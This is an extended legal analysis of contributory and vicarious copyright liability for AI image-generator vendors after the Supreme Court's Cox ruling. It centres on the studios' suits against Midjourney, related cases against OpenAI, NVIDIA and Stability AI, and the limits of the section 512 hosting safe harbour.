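The studios reply that Midjourney has misread *Cox*, a decision about internet service providers. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, they argue that *Cox* does not rule out claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. They say their complaints contain many such allegations. The most important one concerns Explore, the public gallery, which they say Midjourney uses to showcase and promote what its service can make (Yang, 2025, *Framing the Future*).

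In its August reply, Midjourney called the studios' points red herrings and mischaracterisations of its service, some of which the complaints had never alleged. It said the rest relied on bare assertions, unreasonable inferences and, in MLex's words, "third-party conduct not attributable to Midjourney".

That last phrase probably refers to the Explore gallery, since subscribers make the pictures in it. As with direct infringement, much depends on whether Midjourney's staff or its software selects those pictures. Pictures of famous characters that staff chose to attract subscribers would look much more like MiniMax's advertising than pictures that software posts automatically. Midjourney also decided to publish subscribers' prompts in the gallery, so a visitor who admires a picture of Yoda can see how to make one.

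After *Cox*, the studios' letters and Midjourney's missing filters cannot make up for a lack of encouragement.

Midjourney's motion is a closer call than MiniMax's because none of the best-known allegations says that Midjourney itself chose a studio's character for an advertisement. At the pleading stage, a specific allegation that Midjourney promotes its service through the gallery could be enough. A jury would want to know who selects the pictures and why. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that internal messages will matter as well as public ones. *Grokster* supports this, because the Supreme Court relied partly on internal documents about how StreamCast planned to win over Napster's users. If Midjourney has similar documents, the studios can use them to support this claim only if it survives the motion.

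Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by 17 October 2026, the date of PayAuthors' latest report on the motion. If Midjourney wins the motion, the case would continue on the direct and vicarious claims. The judge could also let the studios amend their complaints, although a late request may fail, as it did for the newspapers suing OpenAI.

### What the newspapers and music publishers gave up

Chat GPT Is Eating the World describes Midjourney's motion as following OpenAI's successful strategy. OpenAI got rid of the contributory infringement claims against it, but no judge had to decide whether OpenAI intended users to infringe.

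OpenAI asked Judge Stein for judgment on the pleadings on the *New York Times*'s contributory infringement claim, arguing that the newspaper could not meet the new intent requirement. The *Times* abandoned the claim instead of defending it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*. The claim had relied on knowledge and material contribution, as most such claims did before *Cox*. Inducement would have been hard to argue instead, since OpenAI had little reason to advertise ChatGPT as a way to read old newspaper articles.

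The *Times* tried to bring a new claim against Microsoft, which had supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The newspaper proposed to allege that Microsoft built the platform "exclusively for OpenAI" and designed it specifically for that training. It was trying to describe a service tailored to infringement by OpenAI rather than by ChatGPT's users.

In August 2026, Judge Stein refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add their new theories, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. In the extracts of his ruling quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he does not decide whether a computing platform built for one customer could be a service tailored to infringement.

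Ziff Davis also gave up its contributory claim. Stein dismissed most of it for good, but dismissed the part about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so Ziff Davis may bring that part again. The music publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* had already dropped their secondary claims, even though Judge Lee had allowed those claims to proceed only months earlier.

These retreats show that plaintiffs' lawyers take *Cox* seriously, but they are weak support for Midjourney. Disney and Universal are defending a theory that the Supreme Court expressly kept, whereas the newspapers abandoned one it had just rejected.

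### Notices that a company ignored

A studio that has only warning letters will probably rely on *Grecco v. Twitter*. A photographer's company sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about photographs on the site, and alleged that Twitter did nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a judge of the federal court hearing both studios' cases allowed the company's direct, contributory and vicarious claims to proceed.

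The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) provisionally reads the decision to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement.

This is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. Justice Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence against inducement, but he did not say that a company without them must intend its customers to infringe. If ignoring a notice proved intent, courts would in effect be applying the old knowledge test again. Other trial judges, including Judge Kronstadt, don't have to follow *Grecco*.

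Even if *Grecco* is right, it may not cover the studios' letters. Midjourney says the studios never used its procedure for taking down specific images. Disney could easily start using it for pictures in the gallery, and a vendor that left those pictures up would look worse than one that removed them. But a notice can identify only existing pictures, not images of Darth Vader that subscribers request later.

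Another early ruling helps the studios less than its result suggests. Judge Vince Chhabria let the publisher Entrepreneur Media proceed with a contributory claim against Meta, but his opinion never cited *Cox* and mostly analysed what Meta knew. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026) says it is unclear whether the judge thought the allegations met the new standard.

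Courts have also dismissed such claims. A federal judge rejected music publishers' inducement, contributory and vicarious claims against Meta over 243 songs, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The direct claim survived because the publishers had plausibly alleged that Meta itself copied the songs into its platforms' music libraries. A studio could similarly lose its contributory claim against an image generator's vendor and still win on direct infringement.

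Executives' social media posts can also create legal risk for vendors. In September 2026 a judge in the same Los Angeles court let a contributory claim against Tesla proceed because its chief executive, Elon Musk, had reposted another user's post on X, as reported in PPC Land's *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X*. An executive who reposts a subscriber's Spider-Man video with praise for the generator could give a studio the specific act it needs to support a contributory claim.

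### The whole generator or one feature

The second question in *Cox* is whether the service has substantial lawful uses. The answer can depend on what counts as the service. A complete image generator will almost always have such uses, but a single feature might not.

*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* shows how a plaintiff can focus a claim on one part of a product. Several authors accuse the chip company NVIDIA of training language models on pirated books. They also allege that it gave customers scripts (small programs) for downloading and preparing a training dataset called The Pile, which included about 196,640 books, allegedly including theirs. The scripts came with a much larger toolkit for building language models.

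NVIDIA argued that its toolkit was a general-purpose product, like Cox's internet service. Judge Jon Tigar asked both sides for extra arguments about *Cox*, then rejected the comparison on 5 May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, he agreed with the plaintiffs that the question was about the scripts, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement.

The authors' inducement theory also survived. NVIDIA argued they had to allege advertising or promotion, but Tigar held that advertising is just one example of inducement. Writing and distributing code that fetches copyrighted files could also count. NVIDIA can still try to prove that the scripts had lawful uses or that it had no infringing purpose.

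Patent law, from which the Supreme Court took this part of the test, offers some support for assessing a single feature on its own. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the federal appeals court for patent cases considered the calendar in Microsoft Outlook that lets a user pick a date. Outlook had many lawful uses, but the court looked at the date-picker by itself, so Microsoft could not avoid liability merely by putting it inside a larger program.

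A studio would therefore go too far if it argued that Midjourney's ability to draw Darth Vader is a service with no lawful use. Midjourney did not build a separate Vader tool, and the same trained model draws Vader and the lighthouse. If a court could treat any infringing use as a separate service, Sony should have lost over the Betamax's ability to record Universal's programmes.

A sensible limit would count only a part that the vendor built, named or supplied separately. An "animate" button would then be safe, because people can use it to animate their own drawings. A button labelled "turn me into a Minion" would not be, unless Universal had licensed it. The label would probably also be evidence of inducement, since it suggests the infringing use.

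Someone who distributes a small add-on file that makes a downloadable model draw Shrek reliably is an even better target for a contributory infringement claim, because the file is made to draw one copyrighted character.

The distributor's best reply is that people can use a Shrek add-on for parody, and perhaps for private fan art. If private fan art is fair use, the add-on might have substantial lawful uses. Otherwise, parodies alone seem unlikely to be enough, unless the distributor can show that many people make them. An add-on for the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse would avoid this problem because that version is in the public domain.

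The vendor of the underlying model is not contributorily liable merely because a stranger made the Shrek file. It may be liable if it commissions the file, includes it in a menu or recommends it to users.

### Vendors of downloadable models

Contributory infringement depends less than one might expect on whether the vendor runs the image generator itself. Even a vendor that hosts its generator is no longer liable merely for knowing about infringement and failing to act. Encouraging infringement counts against a vendor whether it hosts the generator or supplies it for users to run. The inducement claims against Grokster and StreamCast succeeded in the Supreme Court although neither company could control its users.

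A downloadable model with many lawful uses resembles the Betamax. Its vendor should be safe from contributory liability if it releases the model with general instructions and sample pictures that don't copy anyone's characters. A release page filled with pictures of Minions and Spider-Man would be as risky as MiniMax's advertisements.

The main case about a downloadable model is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists sued Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. One of their claims was that Stability had induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let that claim proceed, partly because of comments by Stability's chief executive that could plausibly show an intent to induce infringement.

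Stability's chief executive had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick also thought it plausible, on the artists' account of how the model worked, that Stability had designed it to facilitate infringement. Runway objected that another company's chief executive had made the comments, but Orrick let the claims against Runway proceed too, partly because the artists had shown that typing their names into its products produced imitations of their work.

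The same allegations may well not be enough after *Cox*. The boast about compression is evidence that Stability promoted its model's ability to copy, but not clear evidence that it urged anyone to use that ability. The boast also cannot have been literally true of such a small file. Imitations made by prompting with an artist's name show what a product can do, but they do not show that its vendor encouraged that use.

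The artists' argument about design now has to show either that Stability induced infringement or that Stable Diffusion is tailored to it. Tailoring is hard to show because the model can make many kinds of lawful pictures. If the artists proved that the model file contains copies of their works, they would no longer need to prove inducement, because they could sue Stability for direct infringement for distributing the file.

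A December 2025 letter from the parties, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), lists 4 November 2026 for class certification and summary judgment, and 5 April 2027 for trial. At summary judgment, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence to need a trial. The artists will have to support any remaining inducement claim with evidence by that stage, and *Cox* has made that considerably harder than it looked in 2024.

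### Conduct that counts for and against intent

Some of these cases concern other technologies, and several are only pleading-stage rulings, but they give a vendor a fairly good idea of what to avoid.

| What the company did | Case | What it is worth after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised with infringing examples | *Kalem*; *Disney v. MiniMax* | Strong evidence of intent |
| Sought out known infringers as customers | *Grokster* | Strong evidence of intent |
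| Asked users to upload files for named films | *Fung* | Strong evidence of intent |
| Supplied a tool with no other use | *Nazemian* | Enough for liability, if the plaintiff proves it and users infringed |
| Boasted that its product could recreate pictures | *Andersen* | Uncertain, because the ruling came before *Cox* |
| Ignored notices about specific works | *Grecco* | Doubtful |
| Had no filters and earned more as use grew | *Grokster* | Some support, but only with stronger evidence |
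| Knew that customers were infringing | *Cox* | Not enough by itself |
| Advertised uses that might be lawful | *Sony*, as *Grokster* explains it | Little or no evidence of intent |
| Warned or suspended infringers | *Cox* | Evidence against intent |
| Sold a product with substantial lawful uses | *Sony*; *Cox* | Defeats a claim of tailoring, but not one of inducement |

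## Vicarious liability for control and profit

A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. A studio must prove that a user infringed and that the vendor meets both conditions, but it doesn't have to prove that the vendor intended, encouraged or even knew about the infringement.

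Vicarious liability grew out of employment law, under which an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work. Judges extended it to companies that don't employ the infringer but run the place where the infringement happens and profit from it.

### Bootleg records in a chain store

Croft (1964), in *Copyrights-Liability of Store Owner for Sale of Infringing Phonograph Records by Concessionaire*, describes how H. L. Green, the owner of a chain of stores, let another company, Jalen, run the record departments in 23 of them. Jalen ordered and paid for the records and its employees sold them, but those employees had to follow Green's rules and Green could dismiss them for misconduct. Green collected the takings and kept 10 to 12 per cent. Customers did not know that Jalen was a separate business. When Jalen sold bootleg recordings, the owner of several of the songs sued both companies.

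The trial judge dismissed the claim against Green, partly because Green hadn't known the records were unlicensed. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), the Second Circuit reversed after comparing two groups of older cases. In one group, a landlord who charges a fixed rent and doesn't supervise the tenant is not liable when the tenant infringes. In the other, a dance hall owner is liable when the band plays songs without permission, because the owner can control the premises and the music brings in paying customers. Green could discipline the staff and took a share of every sale, so the court treated it like a dance hall owner.

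The court thought it fair to hold even an innocent store liable. Green could have asked where the records came from or protected itself with insurance or an indemnity, and it did have an indemnity from Jalen. Croft notes that a fixed rent would have made Green look more like a landlord. Midjourney's subscriptions raise much the same issue.

### What Napster could see

In 1996 the Ninth Circuit let a record company sue the operator of a swap meet where stallholders sold counterfeit records. The operator took no commission on the records, but the court held that its income from admission, parking and food could count as profit from the infringement because the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for customers.

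Five years later, in *A&M Records v. Napster*, the same court applied that reasoning to file sharing. More free music attracted more users, and Napster's future revenue depended on how many users it had. Napster had also reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and it could search its own index for song titles. The court said a company must use such a power "to its fullest extent" and cannot ignore detectable infringement for the sake of profit.

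But the court limited this duty to what Napster's system allowed. The software could read the names users gave their files but didn't examine the music inside them, so Napster had to police only the index. The court also required the record companies to identify the works and files before Napster had to block them.

*Napster* also helps the studios answer Midjourney's argument, made in its joint report with Disney and Universal, that the law precludes liability for a service capable of substantial lawful uses. That argument comes from the Betamax case, and *Napster* held that it does not apply to vicarious liability. Even a large number of lawful images would therefore not defeat this claim, though they might help Midjourney show that its income comes from sources other than infringement.

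### What Midjourney can stop

The studios argue that Midjourney already controls what its subscribers make. According to Sterne Kessler, the studios point out in their complaint that Midjourney automatically rejects prompts for nudity, political propaganda and hate speech, and that its terms let it block text and terminate repeat infringers' accounts. They say it can refuse prompts for Darth Vader in the same way.

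In the joint report, the studios say that Midjourney refused to animate some pictures of their characters for about two months after launching its video feature, then removed the restriction. If that is true, Midjourney will find it hard to argue that it has no practical way to limit infringement.

Midjourney says in its answer to the complaint that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government. Two Ninth Circuit decisions give this argument some support. In 2007 the court thought Google was unlikely to be vicariously liable for pirated pictures on other people's websites, partly because Google lacked workable image-recognition technology for finding them. In the Zillow case, the court said finding the infringing photographs among users' uploads was "beyond hunting for a needle in a haystack".

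Neither decision fits Midjourney well. Google would have had to search websites it didn't run, whereas every prompt and output passes through Midjourney's own system. Image recognition has also improved greatly since 2007. Zillow had difficulty because a licensed photograph of a kitchen looks exactly like an unlicensed one. Darth Vader is much easier to recognise, and Midjourney presumably knows whether it has a licence from Disney.

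The amount of control varies between the example cases. Midjourney could block the words "Darth Vader" fairly easily. It would have to examine pictures as well as words to stop a Minion that the user describes without naming or a Shrek that the user uploads.

Sterne Kessler warns that a vendor's efforts to block indecent content, such as a nudity filter, can become evidence that it could have stopped infringement. This is a real problem, but dropping the filter would help the vendor little. It would still run the generator and could still close accounts, and the court in *Napster* treated the right to block users as evidence of control.

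A vendor whose customers run the software themselves faces much less risk of vicarious liability. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, Judge Tigar allowed the authors' contributory claim to proceed but dismissed their vicarious claim and let them amend it. Loeb & Loeb explain that the authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it had the legal right or practical ability to stop customers from obtaining or using the pirated books. The judge distinguished NVIDIA from companies that run a central system and can block users from it.

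*Nazemian* weakens the studios' argument that Midjourney chooses its training pictures and could have left theirs out. That choice gives Midjourney control over how it builds its tool, as Stability AI had with Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't show that either company can stop a particular user. The studios' better argument is that Midjourney runs the service and can stop people from using it to infringe, while Stability can't stop someone generating Minions on a home computer. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit cleared Grokster of vicarious liability for similar reasons, and the Supreme Court left that question undecided when it ruled against Grokster for inducement.

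### When Disney was the defendant

Disney itself has argued for a narrow definition of control. It hired an effects company, Digital Domain 3.0, for the 2017 remake of *Beauty and the Beast*. Digital Domain captured the actors' facial movements with MOVA, a program that belonged to Rearden. Rearden sued Disney, and a jury found Disney vicariously liable, awarded $250,638 in damages, and put Disney's profits from the infringement at $345,098. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* says that Rearden had sought $38 million of the film's profits.

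Judge Tigar, who also handled this case, overturned the verdict. He accepted Disney's argument that a company can't control infringement unless it can recognise it. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures*, disagreed that this entitled Disney to win. She didn't decide whether a plaintiff must always prove an ability to identify the infringement, because the jury had enough evidence that Disney could have done so:

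- The film's director and an effects supervisor attended every MOVA session.
- Disney could review the work and end the contract if Digital Domain infringed.
- A month before Disney signed the contract, *The Hollywood Reporter* had published the claim by Rearden's founder that Digital Domain had no licence.
- Rearden's copyright notice appeared on computers at the sessions, although Disney's representatives said they hadn't seen it.

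Disney also said that nobody could have been sure the use was infringing, because a court didn't settle who owned MOVA until after the film came out. Koh replied that certainty isn't necessary. Otherwise vicarious liability would disappear whenever ownership was in dispute or the direct infringer had a serious fair use defence.

That reasoning is a problem for Midjourney, which says it can't know whether a user's picture is fan art, commentary or something worse. Its uncertainty wouldn't excuse it if the picture infringed. A cautious vendor that can't identify genuine parodies might block them too, which would be a real drawback of applying *Rearden* to image generators.

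Midjourney can fairly argue that Disney had far more control over Digital Domain than Midjourney has over its subscribers. Disney hired the company, paid it $31 million and had its own staff present. Disney also had only about 200 suppliers to check, while Midjourney has tens of millions of users. But Koh treated Disney's ability to supervise that many suppliers as a question for the jury, and Napster had not hired its users either. The more users Midjourney has, the less it can rely on staff to check their pictures, but it already uses software for other kinds of moderation.

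### Flat fees and higher tiers

Profit is harder for the studios to prove than control. The Fourth Circuit cleared Cox of vicarious liability on this point in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), two years before Cox won on contributory infringement in the Supreme Court. The trial judge had ruled that Cox profited enough by keeping known infringers as customers to continue collecting their fees. The appeals court disagreed because the fees paid for internet access, and Cox would have received the same amount if all its subscribers had stopped infringing.

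Cox charged more for faster connections, and the record companies tried to use this as evidence that it profited from infringement. According to Ochoa, they showed that file sharing made up 13% of the traffic on Cox's network and that subscribers with at least 20 infringement notices paid higher monthly fees. But a household might pay for faster internet to stream films, play video games or serve many people. The record companies had no evidence that anyone chose Cox, or paid it more, in order to infringe.

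The test is therefore whether the company would have earned less without the infringement. Suppose one vendor charges every subscriber $20 a month, while another charges $10 for up to 200 pictures and $30 for more. Each has three subscribers who make infringing pictures of Darth Vader. At each vendor, the third subscribed only to make those pictures and would leave if the vendor blocked them.

| Subscriber | Other pictures | Vader pictures | Flat fee with Vader | Flat fee without | Tiered fee with Vader | Tiered fee without |
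|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 100 | $20 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Second | 50 | 100 | $20 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Third | 0 | 150 | $20 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Total | 200 | 350 | $60 | $40 | $50 | $20 |

The flat-fee vendor earns $20 a month from infringement, and the tiered vendor earns $30. Usage-based prices help a studio because the Vader pictures push the first subscriber into the higher tier. The second subscriber makes just as many Vader pictures but pays the same amount either way. The third is profitable for both vendors, so a flat fee doesn't protect a company whose customers came for the infringing material.

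The Fourth Circuit accepted that last point. It contrasted Napster, which had grown partly because of pirated music, with AOL, an internet company whose users could reach pirated material through its discussion groups. AOL avoided vicarious liability in 2004 because no evidence showed that customers had joined for that material or left when AOL blocked it.

The studios allege that Midjourney profits in both ways. According to Sterne Kessler, they claim that subscriptions are its only source of revenue, that people who make more pictures buy higher tiers, and that the characters in the Explore gallery attract and keep subscribers. They also cite its revenue growth from more than $200 million in 2023 to $300 million in 2024. The Fashion Law's *Disney and Universal Sue Midjourney Over AI Copyright “Free-Riding” Scheme* reports that they also allege Midjourney attracts subscribers by marketing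 its ability to generate recognisable characters.

The revenue figures prove little, because Midjourney might have grown just as quickly without producing copyrighted characters. In *Giganews*, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that customers came for the plaintiff's own works, not just for pirated material in general. But the benefit doesn't have to be a large share of the company's income. Disney could win even if most subscribers never draw its characters, as long as it can show that some pay for Midjourney because it lets them draw those characters.

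The tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works suggest demand, but they don't show why people subscribed. Someone who tries "yoda" once while making 500 landscapes would probably have paid anyway. Billing records could show how often people moved to a higher tier to make character pictures. Evidence from the two months when Midjourney reportedly refused to animate some characters might be even more useful. If many users cancelled or downgraded then, or if Midjourney lifted the restriction because it was losing money, the studios would have the kind of evidence that was missing in the AOL case.

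In two 2026 rulings, vicarious claims failed before anyone saw such records. In *Eight Mile Style v. Meta*, the publishers of many of Eminem's songs said that Meta profited from unlicensed music through advertising, sponsored posts and subscriptions. Loeb & Loeb report that the judge accepted that Meta had the power to stop or limit the infringement, but dismissed the vicarious claim because the publishers hadn't plausibly connected the money to their songs, and it could have come from many other things. The writers suing NVIDIA in *Nazemian* failed on profit as well as control, because they hadn't shown that access to the pirated books drew customers to the company.

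Disney and Universal have made a more detailed case than either group, connecting particular characters to the gallery and to how Midjourney sets its prices. They may also benefit from a case that Disney is defending over the alleged use of MOVA facial animation software in two *Avengers* films. Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* reports that the judge dismissed the contributory claim but let the vicarious one proceed. On profit, it was enough for Rearden to allege that Disney expected the software to make characters such as Thanos and the Hulk more compelling and so attract a larger audience. By the same reasoning, Spider-Man can plausibly draw people to an image generator.

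In Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024), the record companies argued for a much easier test. They objected that the Fourth Circuit had required profit from the infringing act itself, when profit from the operation in which it occurred should be enough. A 1976 congressional report, quoted by Ochoa, gave them some support. It said that a venue could be liable if it expected commercial gain from its operation and "either direct or indirect benefit" from an infringing performance. The Supreme Court declined to hear this part of the dispute. The Fourth Circuit's test is harder to apply but more sensible, because under the broader one almost any paid service that could close accounts would risk liability for whatever its customers did.

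### The claim that *Cox* left in place

The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Cox decided only the contributory claim, so a studio that can't prove encouragement has good reason to concentrate on vicarious liability. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will do so. Warner Bros. may have prepared for this early. Randall McCarthy observed in IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025) that the Warner Bros. complaint appeared to emphasize secondary liability more than Disney and Universal's had.

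The studios say that Midjourney's July 2026 motion does not challenge their vicarious claim, according to MLex, so Midjourney would have to defend that claim even if the motion succeeded. A vicarious win might be worth less, however, because without proof of wilfulness the maximum statutory damages for 100 films fall from $15 million to $3 million. The studios would cite their warning letters as proof of wilfulness. Ochoa infers from *Cox* that merely knowing about someone else's infringement shouldn't make a contributory infringer wilful, and Midjourney could ask for the same rule for vicarious liability.

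Midjourney could also argue that the Supreme Court's reluctance to expand secondary liability should apply to vicarious claims, which the Copyright Act doesn't expressly create either. Ochoa says that courts have stretched vicarious liability far beyond its origins in the law of principals and agents, since most of them treat the power to cut off a customer as sufficient control. In his view, under an honest reading of *Cox*, holding an internet provider vicariously liable is just as problematic as holding it contributorily liable. Otherwise Cox could be vicariously liable for merely keeping its customers connected, even though it won on contributory liability for the same conduct.

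That is a good argument for internet providers, but it helps Midjourney less. The Court said it was unwilling to go beyond its precedents, and courts were holding dance halls liable decades before Congress passed the 1976 Act. According to the congressional report, a committee also rejected an exemption for the owners of such venues. A company that runs the generator, sees each request and delivers each picture is much more like a dance hall than Cox was. A judge could still apply the Supreme Court's caution to the profit element by making the studios prove that their characters bring in money Midjourney would not otherwise earn.

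## Whether the hosting safe harbour covers generated images

Section 512 of the Copyright Act may still protect a vendor from damages it would otherwise owe, and Midjourney claims that protection in its answer to Disney and Universal. Congress added the section through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, partly so that companies could afford to run websites where the public posts material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists four kinds of service that can qualify: those that transmit data, cache it, store it for users or link to it. The vendor of a hosted image generator would rely on subsection (c), which covers storage.

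If a company qualifies for the safe harbour, it owes no damages for the infringement, whether the claim is direct, contributory or vicarious. A court can still order it to disable access to particular material, close infringers' accounts, or take other steps to prevent infringement at a particular online location. The studios probably couldn't get the much broader injunction they want against Midjourney for anything the safe harbour covers.

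Corwin (2026) argues in *No Safe Harbor* that *Cox v. Sony* has nullified the hosting safe harbour for secondary liability cases. Justice Sotomayor raised the same concern. The argument goes too far for image generators, because their vendors still face direct and vicarious claims.

Section 230, a different US law, protects websites from many claims, including defamation, over what their users post. It doesn't protect them from copyright claims because it expressly leaves intellectual property law unaffected.

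### The conditions of section 512(c)

The Ninth Circuit's *17.32 Copyright—Affirmative Defense*, a model jury instruction, puts the burden of proving the defence on the company. These are the conditions that matter most for a generator:

1. The infringement happened "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user" of material on the company's system.
2. The company didn't know of the specific infringement, or of facts that made it obvious (lawyers call this "red flag" knowledge). If it did know, it removed the material promptly.
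3. It removed material promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner, and had registered an agent to receive such notices.
4. It did not profit directly from infringement that it had the right and ability to control.
5. It had a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, told users about it and reasonably carried it out.

The company also must not interfere with "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to protect their works. Law professor Eric Goldman (2026) writes in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor* that nothing meets the statutory definition of such a measure, so this condition is easy to satisfy.

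Midjourney's terms let it close the accounts of repeat infringers, but it would also have to show that it does so. The standard is lenient. In the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026), a company with millions of contributors did not lose protection for failing to remove one repeat infringer.

The first condition is much harder for a vendor to meet, and the answer may differ between making a picture and keeping it afterwards.

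### Making the picture

Generating a picture of Darth Vader is different from storing one, because the picture has to exist before anyone can store it. Disney's main complaint about outputs is that Midjourney's system creates such pictures. It shouldn't matter here whether the court decides that the user or Midjourney made the copy. If the user made it and Disney sues Midjourney for secondary liability, the infringement is still the making of the picture.

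Midjourney could reply that courts have read "storage" broadly. In a 2012 case about YouTube, the Second Circuit held that the safe harbour extends to software functions that help people reach what users have stored, such as converting a video to another format and playing it. A vendor might call generation another automatic function that runs at a user's command. But unlike YouTube's software, which delivers the same video that the user uploaded, Midjourney's uses a few words to make a picture that the user never had.

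Entertainment lawyer Robert Rosenberg told Bloomberg Government, "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." When the article appeared in September 2025, lawyers had not reached a consensus on whether the safe harbour covers generated images. The statute requires storage at the user's direction, which is not the same as directing a machine to draw something, so Midjourney cannot meet this requirement just by repeating that it only follows its users' directions.

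An uploaded character is a partial exception. If a user uploads a picture of Shrek, the safe harbour could cover the stored file, because the vendor stores it at the user's direction. It might also cover a smaller copy the software makes for display. A new picture of Shrek in a different pose probably isn't covered, because the generator has added content the user didn't supply.

### Keeping the picture in a gallery

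Midjourney has a better argument for what it does with images after generating them. Saving a finished picture in a user's gallery, or showing it on the public Explore page, is much closer to ordinary web hosting. Two recent Second Circuit decisions help show the safe harbour's limits, although neither binds the judge in California.

*McGucken* concerned Shutterstock, a website that licenses photographs. Three contributors uploaded 337 pictures by the photographer Elliot McGucken without permission. Shutterstock licensed 165 of them to customers for a total of $2,131.60, which it shared with the contributors. The trial judge held that the safe harbour protected Shutterstock. In February 2026 the Second Circuit set that ruling aside because a jury could find that Shutterstock, rather than its users, decided which pictures appeared.

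Shutterstock's staff reviewed every picture before it went online. They usually spent 10 to 20 seconds on each and approved about 93% of submissions, which Shutterstock offered as evidence that the check was mechanical. But staff could reject a picture for about 30 reasons, including poor lighting, and could accept a badly focused one if it was a "hard shot to get". The court held that storage is no longer at a user's direction if the company reviews material by hand and applies its own aesthetic, editorial or marketing judgment case by case. Checking for pornography, illegal material or breaches of the site's terms does not have that effect.

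Goldman thinks the opinion "takes a dramatic turn for the worse" at this point. The rule does create an awkward incentive, since a website that carefully checks what it publishes can get less protection than one that doesn't check. LoopNet's staff also checked users' photographs before publication, but the Second Circuit cited that case as an example of cursory screening, which the safe harbour allows.

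The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025). Record companies sued the video website Vimeo over 281 videos that used their music. Vimeo's employees had interacted with all of them, for example by liking them, commenting on them or promoting them on a "Staff Picks" channel. The court still held that Vimeo kept the safe harbour. Users could generally post videos without anyone at Vimeo approving them first, and the company had only 74 employees in 2012, when users were adding about 43,000 videos a day.

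The important difference is that Shutterstock decided whether a picture could appear at all, while Vimeo mostly drew attention to videos that were already there. Applied to a generator's gallery, that suggests three results:

- A gallery that fills automatically has a fairly good chance of protection, even if software removes nudity. Internet Cases describes a ruling that the safe harbour covered Pinterest when its algorithms showed users' images in personalised feeds and notifications.
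- A "staff favourites" page drawn from pictures that users have already made public resembles Vimeo's channel, so it may be protected too.
- A gallery that admits a picture only after an employee judges it attractive enough looks like the worst version of Shutterstock's system.

Vendors can't avoid the third result by using volunteers, because the Ninth Circuit has held that a website can be responsible for what unpaid moderators do when they choose its content.

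All these websites, however, were showing material that other people had supplied. The court in *McGucken* was asking whether a company plays "a sufficiently active role" in how material comes to appear on its platform. Generating an image is a far more active role than looking at one for 15 seconds, even though the court's rule, read literally, would favour a generator because no employee exercises aesthetic judgment over each output. The Ninth Circuit's own test, which does bind the judge in the Midjourney case, is no easier for a generator to meet. It protects a company that had no part in making the infringing material accessible, or took only steps narrowly directed at making users' posts easier to reach.

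Congress meant the safe harbour to protect companies from infringement that other people brought to their websites. If a subscriber saved a Vader picture from Midjourney and posted it on Pinterest, the safe harbour might protect Pinterest, which had nothing to do with making the picture. Midjourney can fairly say that generating a picture and hosting it are separate acts, and it seems odd to treat the same file differently in Midjourney's gallery, but Midjourney's tool generated the picture.

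The argument for safe harbour protection is weakest when nobody chose to keep the image. Midjourney makes outputs public by default, so a user who asked for a superhero fight and got Spider-Man didn't direct the service to draw that character and may not have directed it to publish the image.

A safe harbour that covered only the images stored in Midjourney's gallery might save the company very little money. If Midjourney is liable for generating one picture of Shrek, protection for the stored copies wouldn't reduce the number of Shrek films for which it owes damages.

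### Knowledge, control and profit

If a court did treat a gallery as user storage, the *Vimeo* ruling would help the vendor with the knowledge condition. The *Vimeo* court said that an employee who watches a video containing a famous song can't be expected to know whether the user had a licence or whether the use was fair. It pointed out that even law professors had disagreed about fair use in the Andy Warhol foundation's Supreme Court case, with more than 40 supporting the foundation and about 18 opposing it. An employee who sees a picture of Mickey Mouse as a debt collector is in a similar position, because the use might be fair. A picture of Elsa might also be licensed, for example if it came from an animator who works for Disney.

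*Vimeo* also suggests that the studios' general warning letters are weak evidence that later infringements were obvious to Midjourney. In 2008 the music company EMI sent Vimeo a list of 173 videos and demanded that it remove them and all other EMI music. Vimeo removed the listed videos. The court held that the wider demand did not make later infringements obvious, partly because EMI might have licensed some of its music since then. Under section 512, a company also need not monitor its service for infringement. This supports Midjourney's position that it had no duty to adopt measures specific to the studios' works, but only where the safe harbour applies.

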